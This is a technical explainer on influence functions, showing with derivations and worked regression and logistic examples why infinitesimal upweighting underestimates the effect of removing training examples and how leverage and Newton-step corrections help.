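# Infinitesimal upweighting versus finite removal of training examples

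## How influence functions turn a small change of weight into a prediction about deletion

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples had counted slightly more or less. Most users want to know how the model would differ if the example had never been in the training set. The direct way to find out is to delete the example, retrain, and compare the two models. The difference between them is the removal effect (for a single example, the leave-one-out effect). Measuring it for each of 50,000 examples takes 50,000 training runs, whereas an influence function needs only the existing model. It gives the rate at which that model responds to a small change in the example's weight, and the user estimates the removal effect by multiplying this rate by the change in weight that a full deletion would make.

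Statisticians had worked out the method by the early 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to machine learning and used it to find mislabeled emails in a spam dataset and to trace a hospital model's errors to four children among the training patients. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) applied approximations of it to language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

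### Training as a weighted sum

A model's behavior depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets; write them together as θ. For training example i, the loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ fits that example. Training searches for the θ with the smallest total loss. To bring deletion into the picture, attach a weight wᵢ to each of the n examples and write

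θ(w) = the θ that minimizes w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ)

Ordinary training gives every example weight 1, and deleting an example gives it weight 0. A weight of 0.99 doesn't correspond to any dataset one could collect, but the weighted training loss can still be minimized. The trained parameters are therefore a function of continuous weights, and one can differentiate that function. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) treats other kinds of refitting in the same way. Cross-validation holds out part of the data for testing, so some of the weights are zero. The bootstrap draws a new dataset from the old one with repeats, so each weight is the number of times that example was drawn.

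The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the gradient of the total loss is zero at its minimum. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly those slopes change as the parameters move. For the same increase in loss, the parameters can move much further from the minimum in a flat direction than in a highly curved one.

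We also choose a measurement f(θ), a single number to track, rather than compare two models parameter by parameter. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, track the prediction on a test point, the loss on that test point, or the total loss on the removed examples. The removal effect on a measurement is its value after retraining minus its value before.

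### The weight path and its slope

The removal of a set of examples can be described as a gradual change in their weights. Each example in the set has weight 1 − t, where t runs from 0 to 1, and every other example keeps weight 1. The resulting models θ(t) form the weight path, which runs from the model trained with the set to the model trained without it. The influence estimate comes from the slope of this path at t = 0.

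At every point on the path the weighted total loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. Write L for the loss summed over all n examples and g for the summed gradient of the removed ones. Then

∇L(θ(t)) − t·g(θ(t)) = 0

This holds for every t, so the left side has derivative zero as well. It depends on t directly, through the factor in front of g, and indirectly, because the parameters move. The product and chain rules give

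[H − t·H_rem] θ′(t) − g = 0

where H is the Hessian of L, H_rem is the part of it that the removed examples contribute, and every term takes its value at θ(t). Solving for the slope,

θ′(t) = [H − t·H_rem]⁻¹ g

The implicit function theorem justifies the step: if the matrix in brackets is invertible, the zero-gradient condition really does fix θ as a smooth function of t nearby. At t = 0 the second term in the brackets vanishes and the slope is H⁻¹g, which involves nothing but the model trained on all the data. Following that slope over the whole distance from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

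parameter change ≈ H⁻¹g

measurement change ≈ ∇fᵀH⁻¹g

The last line is the influence estimate. Here ∇f is the gradient of the measurement, and the superscript T means that we multiply ∇f and the vector H⁻¹g entry by entry and add the products.

The vector g points in the direction that increases the loss on the removed examples, and removing them moves the parameters that way. Multiplying by H⁻¹ lengthens the movement along directions where the training loss is flat and shortens it along curved ones, where the loss rises faster. Koh and Liang checked that this factor matters, using a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful because pixel values are never negative, but many of these images turned out to be harmful when the factor was included.

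It also makes the method efficient. We solve for H⁻¹∇f once per measurement, then take its dot product with each training example's gradient. Since g is a sum over the removed examples, the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, as long as the measurement does not depend on which examples are in the group.

### Two straight lines

The estimate uses linear approximations for both the change in the parameters as the example's weight falls and the change in the measurement as the parameters move. *RelatIF* (2020) writes the two approximations as separate equations, which is useful because their errors can shift the estimate in different directions.

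Take a model with one parameter θ, data values 2, 4, 4 and 10, and loss ½(θ − x)² for each value x. The minimizer is the mean, 5. Deleting the 10 moves it to 3.33, a change of −1.67. The influence estimate divides the deleted example's gradient, 5 − 10 = −5, by the summed Hessian, 4, which gives −1.25, a quarter too small. As the weight on the 10 falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1, the slope of the minimizer's path steepens from −1.25 to −2.22. The true change is the average slope over this path. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) draws the same connection for linear regression generally.

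The prediction falls short because H still includes the curvature of the removed example. Dividing by 3 instead of 4 would have given the exact answer here. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) likewise excludes the removed example from the Hessian in its leave-one-out formula.

Now let the measurement be the loss on a test value of 3, ½(θ − 3)². Deletion lowers it from 2 to about 0.06, a change of −1.94. The loss has slope 2 at θ = 5, so the influence estimate is 2 × (−1.25) = −2.5, which overestimates the drop. Using the true parameter change instead of the estimated one would give −3.33, which is worse. The tangent to the loss overestimates the drop, and underestimating the parameter change partly cancels that error. A good match on test loss is therefore weak evidence that either linear approximation is accurate.

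One can avoid the linear approximation of the measurement f by computing the shifted parameters and evaluating f there directly, which gives −1.72 in the example. This takes more computation, because each deletion needs its own vector H⁻¹g and its own evaluation of f, whereas with the linear approximation a single solve for H⁻¹∇f covers all the training examples. When the measurement is the raw prediction of a linear model, the linear approximation of f is exact, because the prediction is already linear in the parameters.

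### Signs and scales

Published formulas for the same estimate differ in sign and in factors of n. Koh and Liang average the losses instead of summing them, and add a small extra weight ε to one example:

minimize (1/n)·(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) + ε·ℓₖ

The derivative of the parameters with respect to ε is −H_avg⁻¹g, where H_avg is the Hessian of the average loss. The minus sign appears because adding weight to example k moves the parameters towards a better fit on it. Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so deletion means ε = −1/n. Multiplying the derivative by −1/n gives (1/n)·H_avg⁻¹g, which equals H⁻¹g because the summed Hessian H is n times H_avg. In the example above, H_avg is 1 and the derivative is +5, so multiplying by −¼ gives −1.25, as before.

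Some formulas apply only part of the conversion. Sindlinger and colleagues flip the sign to match removal but use the averaged Hessian without the factor 1/n, so their basic formula gives n times the predicted change in loss. This doesn't affect the ranking of training examples. They then scale the gradients to unit length so that a few very large ones don't dominate. This scaling can change the ranking, and the resulting similarity score no longer predicts how much deleting an example would change the loss.

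The older statistical convention replaces the data distribution F with the mixture (1 − ε)F + εδₓ, where δₓ puts all its mass on the point x. *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) takes this notation from the statistician Frank Hampel. Raising the weight of x now lowers every other weight, so the total stays at 1. Breheny's *The Jackknife* shows that deletion corresponds to ε = −1/(n − 1). For the mean of the four numbers, this gives the exact change, −⅓ × 5 = −1.67, because a mean is a linear function of the mixture. Using 1/n instead of 1/(n − 1) accounts for the whole error with four examples, but the difference hardly matters with 50,000.

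Many models include a penalty on large parameters to keep the fit stable. Koh and Liang fold this penalty into each example's loss, so deleting an example also deletes its share of the penalty. Koh and colleagues keep the penalty as a separate term, which stays at full strength after a deletion. The two approaches correspond to slightly different retraining runs, so a fair test compares each estimate with the run that treats the penalty the same way.

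### What the derivation needs

The loss has to be smooth because the derivation differentiates it twice. Koh and Liang tried the method on a support vector machine, a classifier whose "hinge" loss is two straight pieces joined at a corner, and the influence estimates were considerably too large. The second derivative is zero on a straight piece, however close the example lies to the corner, so the formula cannot account for the loss leveling off past the corner. When they replaced the corner with a very tight smooth curve, for the influence calculation only, the correlation between the estimates and the actual changes was 0.95.

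Training must also have reached a minimum, and that minimum must be unique. If the total gradient is not zero at the trained parameters, the derivation's first equation is false. If there are several minima, retraining may reach a different one from the one at the end of the path. The Hessian must also be invertible. A perfectly flat direction leaves H⁻¹ undefined, and a nearly flat one makes the estimate enormous. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant to the Hessian's diagonal and so changes the problem slightly to make it solvable. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate these conditions.

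Even when all of this holds, the implicit function theorem guarantees only a smooth path in some neighborhood of the starting point. It does not specify how large that neighborhood is or how much the path bends inside it. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) also bases its derivation on this theorem.

Giordano and colleagues bound the error of this estimate. Let δ be the largest shift that a reweighting causes in the average gradient or the average Hessian, anywhere in the region of allowed parameters. If δ is small enough, the error in the predicted parameters is at most a constant times δ². If the number of deletions is fixed and individual gradients stay bounded, the error therefore shrinks like 1/n² as the dataset grows, while the parameter change itself typically shrinks like 1/n. This is the best general reason to trust the estimate for one example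 among many. But the constant includes the square of the largest norm the inverse Hessian can have, so nearly flat directions can make the bound useless in practice.

### From the jackknife to machine learning

Jaeckel's 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum, *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, starts from the ordinary jackknife, which recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn and uses the spread of the results to judge the estimate's variance and bias. Jaeckel proposed giving an observation "only slightly less weight than the others" and taking the limit as the missing weight ε goes to zero. Jaeckel expands the estimate in powers of ε, notes that ε = 1/n is full omission, and derives the one-parameter version of the formula above. The purpose was to calculate the estimate's variance, which is a sum over all observations, rather than to predict the effect of deleting a particular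 one.

Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) used essentially the same derivative to study how sensitive an estimator is to small changes in the data. Jaeckel had already cited Hampel's 1968 thesis, so the two lines of work overlapped from the start.

*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) studies the effect of deleting an observation. In linear regression, the exact coefficients after deleting any one observation can be calculated from the full fit, so the model doesn't need to be refitted. Cook's diagnostic measures how far the coefficients move, relative to their statistical uncertainty. In a dataset of US employment from 1947 to 1962, deleting 1951 had the greatest effect. The year 1956 had the largest residual (the gap between observed and fitted value) after adjusting for its standard error, but deleting it had much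 less effect.

Koh and Liang used the derivative to predict the effect of deleting training examples in machine learning, and compared the predictions with actual retraining. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 handwritten digits, picked a misclassified test image, and deleted, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it. Predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Because they selected images by predicted influence, the test would have missed any image with a small predicted influence but a large actual one. They also tried a small neural network that had not finished converging, with damping, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes over the 100 most influential images. For that network, retraining continued from the already trained parameters (a warm start) instead of starting afresh.

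### Ranking effects and getting their size right

A correlation of 0.86 is good evidence that the estimates put the deletions in roughly the right order, but it does not show how large the errors are. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would be 1 and every prediction would be off by 50%. Koh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they deleted groups of up to a quarter of the training data for logistic regression models. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, but the absolute and relative errors could be large, mostly because the estimates were too small.

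A ranking of examples by estimated influence is enough for choosing a hundred suspicious labels to inspect. But predicting whether deleting a data source would push a model's error over some limit requires the size of the change, which a correlation doesn't measure. A test of influence estimates should therefore report correlation and absolute error separately.

A derivative can also rank examples incorrectly. *Assessment of Local Influence* (Cook, 1986) plots how far a regression's fitted values move as one observation's weight varies, for two hypothetical observations whose deletion has exactly the same effect. One has unusual inputs and a small residual, and the other has ordinary inputs and a large residual. Near full weight, the curve for the unusual observation is almost flat, with a curvature of about 0.02 against 6.9 for the other. A derivative taken at full weight would therefore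 rank the ordinary observation far above the unusual one. The curves differ because of leverage, the share of the loss's curvature along an observation's own direction that the observation itself supplies. Leverage is 0.95 for the unusual observation and 0.01 for the ordinary one.

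## Removing one example from a linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of inputs x by the weighted sum xᵀθ, and its usual loss on one example is half the squared error, ½(xᵀθ − y)². The influence estimate for deleting an example is too small, equal to the true parameter change multiplied by 1 − h, where h is the leverage of the deleted example. This error occurs even though linear regression should be the easiest case for an influence function, because the loss is exactly quadratic. Its curvature is therefore the same at every θ, and it has only one minimum if the Hessian is invertible.

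### The exact path

An example with inputs x and target y has residual e = y − xᵀθ at the trained parameters θ. The gradient of its loss there is g = −e·x, and its contribution to the Hessian H is the matrix xxᵀ, which depends on neither θ nor y. H is the sum of these matrices over the training set.

Now let the example's weight fall to 1 − t. The Hessian of the weighted loss becomes H − t·xxᵀ. At the original parameters the gradient of the weighted loss is −t·g, since the full gradient was zero there and a fraction t of this example's share has gone. For a quadratic loss, a single step that multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian lands exactly on the minimum, so

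θ(t) − θ(0) = t·(H − t·xxᵀ)⁻¹ g

The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse in terms of the old one. It applies whenever a matrix changes by a multiple of one vector times its own transpose:

(H − t·xxᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + t·H⁻¹xxᵀH⁻¹ / (1 − t·h), where h = xᵀH⁻¹x

Because g is a multiple of x, the product H⁻¹xxᵀH⁻¹g is just h·H⁻¹g. The two terms then combine into

θ(t) − θ(0) = t·H⁻¹g / (1 − t·h)

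The slope of this path at t = 0 is H⁻¹g, which is the influence estimate. At t = 1 the formula gives the removal effect, H⁻¹g / (1 − h). The estimate is therefore the true change times 1 − h. This factor is the same for every parameter, so the estimate has the right direction and only its length is wrong. The estimated change in any test prediction xᵀθ is off by the same factor. In the example of the mean of four numbers, each number had leverage ¼, so the estimate was a quarter too small.

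The number h = xᵀH⁻¹x is the same leverage that separated Cook's two hypothetical observations. Deletion moves the parameters along the direction v = H⁻¹x, and h is the fraction of the total loss's curvature in that direction that comes from the example itself. The total curvature is vᵀHv = h, and the example contributes (xᵀv)² = h² of it. Leverage depends only on the inputs, so one can compute it before seeing any y.

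### The curvature that leaves with the example

Expanding 1/(1 − h) as a geometric series splits the removal effect into the influence estimate and everything it misses:

H⁻¹g / (1 − h) = H⁻¹g + h·H⁻¹g + h²·H⁻¹g + …

The later terms arise because moving the parameters by H⁻¹g after deleting the example would reach the new minimum if the curvature were still H, but the remaining examples supply only H − xxᵀ. After this step, their gradient is −h·g instead of zero. A second step with the same outdated H adds h·H⁻¹g and leaves a gradient of −h²·g, a third adds h²·H⁻¹g, and so on. Each step leaves a fraction h of the previous gradient because the deleted example supplied that fraction of the curvature.

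*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that keeping k terms of this series is the same as taking a k-th order Taylor expansion in the example's weight. For a single example, the relative error after k terms is hᵏ. Going from first to second order therefore cuts the error from 10% to 1% when the leverage h is 0.1, but only from 90% to 81% when h is 0.9, where it is better to divide by 1 − h.

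### Five points and a line through the origin

Suppose we fit the one-parameter model y = θx to three points at (1, 1) and two points at (2, 0). The Hessian is the sum of the squared inputs, 3·1 + 2·4 = 11. The sum of the products xy is 3, so the fitted slope is 3/11, or about 0.273.

We now remove one of the two points at x = 2. The model predicts 6/11 there and the target is 0, so the point's gradient is 2 × 6/11 = 12/11. Dividing by 11 gives an influence estimate of 0.099. After the deletion, the sum of squared inputs is 7 and the sum of products is still 3, so the new slope is 3/7, or 0.429, and the true change is 0.156. The point's leverage is 4/11, so the estimate is 1 − 4/11 = 7/11 of the true change. Adding the next two terms of the series raises the estimate to 0.135 and then to 0.148.

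| Point removed | Residual | Leverage | Influence estimate | True change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 1 | 0.727 | 0.091 | −0.066 | −0.073 |
| x = 2, y = 0 | −0.545 | 0.364 | 0.099 | 0.156 |

The points at x = 2 have the smaller residuals and the larger effects. The influence estimate gets this order right, but it makes a point at x = 2 look 1.5 times as influential as a point at x = 1, when the true ratio is 2.1. (Removing both points at x = 2 is a separate problem, since deleting one raises the leverage of the other.)

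Unequal leverage also means that no single scale factor can correct every estimate. Breheny uses 1/(n − 1) in place of 1/n, which multiplies every estimate by n/(n − 1). This is the right correction for a mean, where every example has leverage 1/n, but the wrong one for nearly every regression with inputs that vary.

### How much leverage there is to go round

The leverages in a linear regression always add up to d, the number of fitted parameters. The proof takes one line, using the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

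Σ xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ = trace(H⁻¹ Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ) = trace(H⁻¹H) = d

The leverages sum to d, which in the five-point example is 3 × 1/11 + 2 × 4/11 = 1. The average leverage is therefore d/n, and the average of 1 − h is 1 − d/n.

With 50,000 examples and 10 parameters, the average shortfall is 0.02%, which we can ignore for most purposes. The shortfall for an individual example may still be far from the average. In *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, Welsch and Kuh (1977) suggest looking more closely at any observation with leverage above 2d/n, a cutoff they found works well in practice.

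The influence estimate becomes much less accurate as d approaches n. With twice as many examples as parameters, it is on average half the true change, and with 10% more examples than parameters, it is about 9%. At d = n, assuming H is still invertible, every leverage is 1. The model then fits every example perfectly, so all the residuals and influence estimates are zero. But deleting any example would leave too few to determine the parameters. Welsch and Kuh describe a single observation with h = 1 as having one parameter, in effect, dedicated to fitting it.

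In the classical limit, where d stays fixed as n grows, the influence of an example converges to a function of that example alone. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* studies the case where n and d grow in proportion. In that case, the effect of a deletion also depends on all the other training examples. The paper assumes the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. The leverages are then all nearly equal when n and d are large, so the influence estimates are too small by roughly a common factor. Their ranking should still be right even though their sizes are badly wrong. I would not count on this for real datasets, where a few examples often have inputs unlike the rest.

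A ridge penalty lowers the leverage of the training examples. It adds ½λ‖θ‖² to the training loss, and so adds λ to every diagonal entry of H. If the penalty stays at full strength after the deletion, the derivation above still holds with the new H. Welsch and Kuh point out that ridge regression is the same as ordinary regression on a dataset with d extra rows, one per parameter, each pulling its parameter towards zero. The leverages of all the rows still sum to d, but the artificial rows account for part of that total, so the leverages of the real examples sum to less than d.

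Setting λ = 5 in the five-point example raises H from 11 to 16 and lowers the leverage of a point at x = 2 from 0.36 to 0.25. Deleting that point now changes the slope by 0.0625, compared with an influence estimate of 0.047. The relative error is smaller than it was without the penalty, but the model is also much less sensitive to the deletion, which previously changed the slope by 0.156. Choosing a penalty only to improve the influence estimates would make them more accurate, but they would describe a different model.

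Experiments on real data show the same pattern. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) trained a classifier with 512 input features on random subsamples of 40,000 film reviews. The influence estimates were accurate when n was much larger than d and became increasingly too small as n decreased. On 1,800 dog and fish photographs with 2,048 features each, the estimates were accurate only under a strong penalty. These tests used logistic regression and deleted groups of examples, so leverage is not the only source of error. Still, dividing each example's estimate by its own 1 − h, a correction known as rescaled influence, removed most of the shortfall.

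### Why a high-leverage example can look harmless

Leverage also measures how strongly an example pulls the fit towards itself. Hoaglin and Welsch, in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, study the matrix that turns the observed y values into the fitted ones. Its diagonal entries are the leverages, so raising an example's y by 1 raises its own fitted value by h. The fitted value is a compromise between the example's own y, with weight h, and the prediction that the other examples would make without it, with weight 1 − h. Subtracting from y gives

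residual = (1 − h) × (y − prediction without the example)

At h = 0.95, an example that lies 20 units from the prediction of a model fitted without it has a residual of only 1 in the full fit. The influence estimate is proportional to this residual, while the true change is proportional to 20, which is the residual divided by 1 − h. In the five-point example, a point at x = 2 has a residual of −0.545, but the line fitted without it misses it by 0.857.

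The path formula explains the nearly flat curve for the unusual observation in Cook's 1986 comparison. When a fraction t of an observation's weight has been removed, t(1 − h)/(1 − t·h) of the full deletion effect has occurred, where h is the observation's leverage. Removing half the weight produces 5% of the full effect for an observation with leverage 0.95 and 50% for one with leverage 0.01. Removing nine-tenths produces 31% and 90%. Most of the unusual observation's effect occurs at the very end of the path, because a tenth of its normal weight is still enough to keep the fit close to it.

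Giving an observation a tenth of the weight amounts to assuming that its variance is ten times as large. Cook notes that one could do this to the unusual observation without serious consequences, and did not treat the flat start as a defect of the derivative. Small changes in weight are relevant when an observation might be somewhat noisier than the rest, and deletion is relevant when it may be a gross error that carries no information.

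When leverage differs greatly between examples, ranking them by influence estimate can also give the wrong order. Suppose that one example has an influence estimate of 0.10 and leverage 0.1, and another has an estimate of 0.08 and leverage 0.5. The true changes are 0.11 and 0.16, so removing the second has the larger effect. Hu and colleagues prove that whenever two examples differ in leverage, one can choose the targets and a test point so that the example with the largest influence estimate is not the most influential. In a small dataset they plot, one point has the largest estimate, but removing the point with the most leverage changes the test prediction more. They note that the estimates can be highly correlated with the true effects overall and still be misleading about the extreme examples, which are usually the ones people are looking for.

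### DFBETA and Cook's distance

Standard regression software has long reported the exact deletion effect. DFBETA, short for "difference in beta" (the usual symbol for a regression coefficient), is the coefficient with the example minus the coefficient without it. This is the removal effect with its sign reversed, including the division by 1 − h. DFBETAS divides DFBETA by the coefficient's standard error, using an error variance estimated without the example, which makes changes comparable across coefficients measured in different units.

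Welsch and Kuh considered using a derivative instead of deletion. They calculated the slope of the coefficients with respect to the example's weight at full weight, which is proportional to H⁻¹g, and as the weight approaches zero, which is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − h)². They preferred deletion, partly because it is intuitive and partly because it is a compromise between the two slopes. The coefficient change from deletion is the geometric mean of the two slopes.

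Cook's distance combines the changes in all the coefficients into one number:

D = e²·h / (d·s²·(1 − h)²)

where s² is the estimated variance of the errors. Apart from the scaling by d·s², this is the squared movement of all the fitted values when the example is deleted. Replacing the true parameter change with the influence estimate multiplies D by (1 − h)², which cancels the same factor in the denominator and leaves e²·h / (d·s²).

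We can calculate how much this matters on real data from the table Cook published in 1977 for the US employment figures. The regression fits seven coefficients to 16 years of data, so the average leverage is 0.44. The table below gives the four years with the largest Cook's distances.

| Year | Leverage | Cook's distance | Same measure from the influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.091 |
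| 1962 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.045 |
| 1950 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.096 |
| 1956 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.105 |

Deleting the 1951 observation moves the coefficients to the edge of their 35% confidence region. The influence estimate ranks 1956 first and 1951 third. It also makes 1962 look less than half as important as 1956, when 1962 is actually about twice as important. All of this error comes from omitting the factor 1 − h. Computing that factor takes one extra multiplication by H⁻¹ per example.

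## When the curvature changes as the model moves

In linear regression, dividing the influence estimate by 1 − h gives the exact effect of removing an example, because squared error has the same curvature at every θ. With most other losses, the curvature depends on θ. In logistic regression, the predicted probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−xᵀθ)), and each example contributes p(1 − p)·xxᵀ to the Hessian. The same example contributes about 25 times as much curvature at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01. Deleting an example removes its own curvature from the total and also changes the curvature of every remaining example, because moving the parameters changes their predicted probabilities.

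The Newton step corrects for the missing curvature but not for the altered curvature. With g for the summed gradient of the removed examples and H_rem for their part of the Hessian, the two predictions of the parameter change are

influence estimate = H⁻¹g

Newton step = (H − H_rem)⁻¹g

The influence function and the Newton step both use the Hessian at the original parameters. *Approximate Cross-validation* (Wilson, Kasy and Mackey, 2020) describes the Newton step as a move to the exact minimum of a quadratic that matches the remaining examples' loss in value, slope and curvature at the original parameters. If the loss is itself quadratic, the Newton step equals the removal effect. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) traces the Newton step to Daryl Pregibon's 1981 work on logistic regression.

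If a model's loss depends on the parameters only through xᵀθ, the correction for a single example is again a division by 1 − h. The example's part of the Hessian is c·xxᵀ, where c is the second derivative of its loss with respect to xᵀθ. *Approximate Cross-Validation with Low-Rank Data in High Dimensions* (2020) applies the Sherman–Morrison formula to get H⁻¹g/(1 − h), with h = c·xᵀH⁻¹x. Since c is 1 for squared error but p(1 − p) for logistic regression, the leverage h in logistic regression depends on the fitted model as well as on the inputs.

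Koh and colleagues use the Newton step to split the error of the influence estimate:

true effect − influence estimate = (true effect − Newton step) + (Newton step − influence estimate)

The last bracketed term arises because removing the examples also removes their curvature, which was the only source of error in linear regression. The bracketed term before it arises because the remaining curvature changes as the parameters move, so it depends on the third derivatives of the loss. If we measure something other than the parameters, the curvature of that measurement adds further error. The losses below are convex, so any minimum is a global minimum.

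### A model with only an intercept

Suppose a logistic regression has no inputs, only an intercept θ, so that it predicts the same probability p for all n examples. If m of them are positive, the gradient of the total loss is np − m. Training therefore sets p to m/n, which means θ = log(m/(n − m)). Deleting one positive example changes the numerator to m − 1, so the true change in θ is

log((m − 1)/(n − m)) − log(m/(n − m)) = log(1 − 1/m)

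The deleted example has gradient p − 1 = −(n − m)/n, and the Hessian is np(1 − p) = m(n − m)/n. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian gives an influence estimate of −1/m. The Newton step uses the curvature of the n − 1 remaining examples instead of all n, which gives −n/(m(n − 1)). Every example has leverage 1/n.

| Examples | Positives | Deleted example | Influence estimate | Newton step | True change in θ |
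|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | positive | −0.200 | −0.222 | −0.223 |
| 10 | 2 | positive | −0.500 | −0.556 | −0.693 |
| 10 | 2 | negative | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| 1,000 | 2 | positive | −0.500 | −0.501 | −0.693 |
| 10 | 1 | positive | −1.000 | −1.111 | −∞ |

With five positives out of ten, the Newton step removes 96% of the error. The curvature p(1 − p) peaks at p = 0.5 and barely changes nearby, so almost all of the error comes from the missing example.

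With two positives, deleting one moves p from 0.2 to 0.11, and each remaining example's curvature falls from 0.16 to 0.10. The Newton step divides by the old curvature, so it is too small. Only 29% of the influence estimate's error comes from losing the deleted example's own curvature. Deleting a negative example moves p towards 0.5, where the curvature is higher, so the Newton step is too large.

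The row with 1,000 examples shows that low leverage does not guarantee an accurate estimate. Leverage there is 0.001, so dividing by 1 − h changes almost nothing, yet the influence estimate is still 28% too small. The error depends on the number of positives, regardless of how many negatives there are. Datasets about fraud or rare diseases can have few positives among many negatives.

With a single positive, deletion leaves only negatives, and the remaining loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as θ goes to minus infinity. Both predictions are nevertheless finite and ordinary in size. When a fraction t of one positive's weight has been removed, θ has changed by log(1 − t/m), and the slope of this path is −1/(m − t). For m = 1, the slope is −1 at full weight and steepens without limit as t approaches 1. Removing 90% of the weight moves θ by −2.3, and removing 99% moves it by −4.6.

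The choice of measurement can hide all of this. If the measurement is the predicted probability instead of θ, deleting the only positive takes it from 0.1 to 0. The influence estimate multiplies the estimated change in θ by the slope p(1 − p), which gives −0.09, 10% short of the true change. The predicted probability here is the mean of the labels, and for a mean the influence estimate equals the true change times 1 − h. The errors of the two linear approximations, one for the parameters and one for the measurement, nearly cancel. They do not cancel if the measurement is the loss on a positive test example, which becomes infinite after the deletion, while the influence estimate is a rise of 0.9.

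### The second-order term

Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, differentiate the weight path repeatedly to obtain a Taylor series for the retrained parameters. Write v for the influence estimate H⁻¹g, and T[v, v] for the third derivatives of the total loss applied twice to v. This vector describes how fast the Hessian changes along v. The second-order term of the series is

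H⁻¹H_rem·v − ½·H⁻¹T[v, v]

The Newton step includes the part with H_rem, which accounts for curvature that leaves with the data, but omits the part with T, which accounts for curvature that changes with the parameters. In the intercept model with n = 10 and m = 2, the two parts are −0.050 and −0.075, and adding them improves the prediction from −0.500 to −0.625. The next order brings it to −0.667, against a true change of −0.693. For m = 1 the series is −1 − ½ − ⅓ − …, which does go to minus infinity but reaches only −5.2 after 100 terms.

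Computing further terms takes relatively little extra computation, because every order reuses the same inverse Hessian and needs the higher derivatives only along particular directions. Automatic differentiation can compute these directional derivatives without storing the full arrays, but each new set of deletions needs its own directions.

The higher-order analysis extends δ, the largest shift that a reweighting causes in the average gradient or Hessian, to cover the higher derivatives too. If the average loss keeps a minimum amount of curvature and δ is small enough, a series with k terms has an error bound of order δᵏ⁺¹. For k = 1, this agrees with the δ² bound in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*. The leading part of the new bound also separates the two sources of error. One term multiplies the third derivatives by the cube of the inverse curvature, and the other contains twice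 the square of the inverse curvature and no third derivatives.

How quickly δ shrinks depends on which examples one deletes. The 1/n² error rate for single deletions requires individual gradients to stay bounded as the dataset grows, which is a strong assumption. Giordano and colleagues give the example of estimating the mean of normally distributed data, where the largest gradient grows without limit as more data arrive, although the average squared gradient converges. When only the average is bounded, the guarantee over all single deletions weakens to 1/n. The 1/n² rate still holds, with high probability, for a fixed number of examples chosen at random, but a search for the most extreme examples has only the 1/n guarantee.

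The same paper describes a reweighting for which the bound is useless. All the weight goes to the example with the largest gradient, so δ stays at least as large as that gradient no matter how large the dataset is.

The intercept model with two positives breaks a different assumption. As the number of negatives grows, p approaches 0 and so does the average curvature p(1 − p), which makes the constant in the bound grow without limit. If the number of positives m grows in proportion to n instead, the error of the influence estimate is about 1/(2m²), so it shrinks like 1/n².

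### The older bound on the Newton step

For the Newton step, the standard bound before 2025 rested on three numbers. Let G be the largest gradient of any single example at the trained parameters. Let M limit how much the Hessian of the remaining loss can change per unit of movement, and let C be the largest norm its inverse can have at any θ. After the deletion of k examples,

Newton error ≤ ½·M·C³·k²·G²

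If the curvature stayed constant, the gradient of the remaining loss would be zero at the end of the Newton step. Because the Hessian changes along the way, a gradient remains, with size at most ½M times the squared length of the step. The removed gradients sum to at most kG, so the step's length is at most CkG. Squaring this gives k²G² and two of the three factors of C. The third converts the remaining gradient into a distance from the minimum, since a point with a small gradient can still be far from the minimum if the loss is nearly flat.

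Koh and colleagues prove a version of this for measurements that change at a limited rate. It correctly gives zero for quadratic losses, where M = 0. For logistic regression without a penalty, C is infinite. In the intercept model, each example contributes a curvature of 0.25 at θ = 0 and 0.00005 at θ = −10, so the curvature has no positive lower bound across all θ. The same happens with more inputs, because p(1 − p) falls exponentially as xᵀθ moves away from zero.

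A ridge penalty keeps the curvature above a minimum, but that minimum can be very small. The penalties that cross-validation selected in Koh and colleagues' main experiments were between 0.0001 and 0.022 per training example, and the inverse cube of 0.0001 is a trillion. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that the best penalty per example for prediction typically shrinks like d/n, where d is the number of parameters. They calculate that the older bound then grows like k²n/d², so collecting more data makes the guarantee worse.

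This matters in practice for machine unlearning, where a company updates a model to remove someone's data without retraining it. Methods with formal guarantees add random noise to mask the difference between the updated model and a retrained one. They have to scale the noise to the best available bound on that difference, so a loose bound makes the model less accurate by adding more noise than the difference requires.

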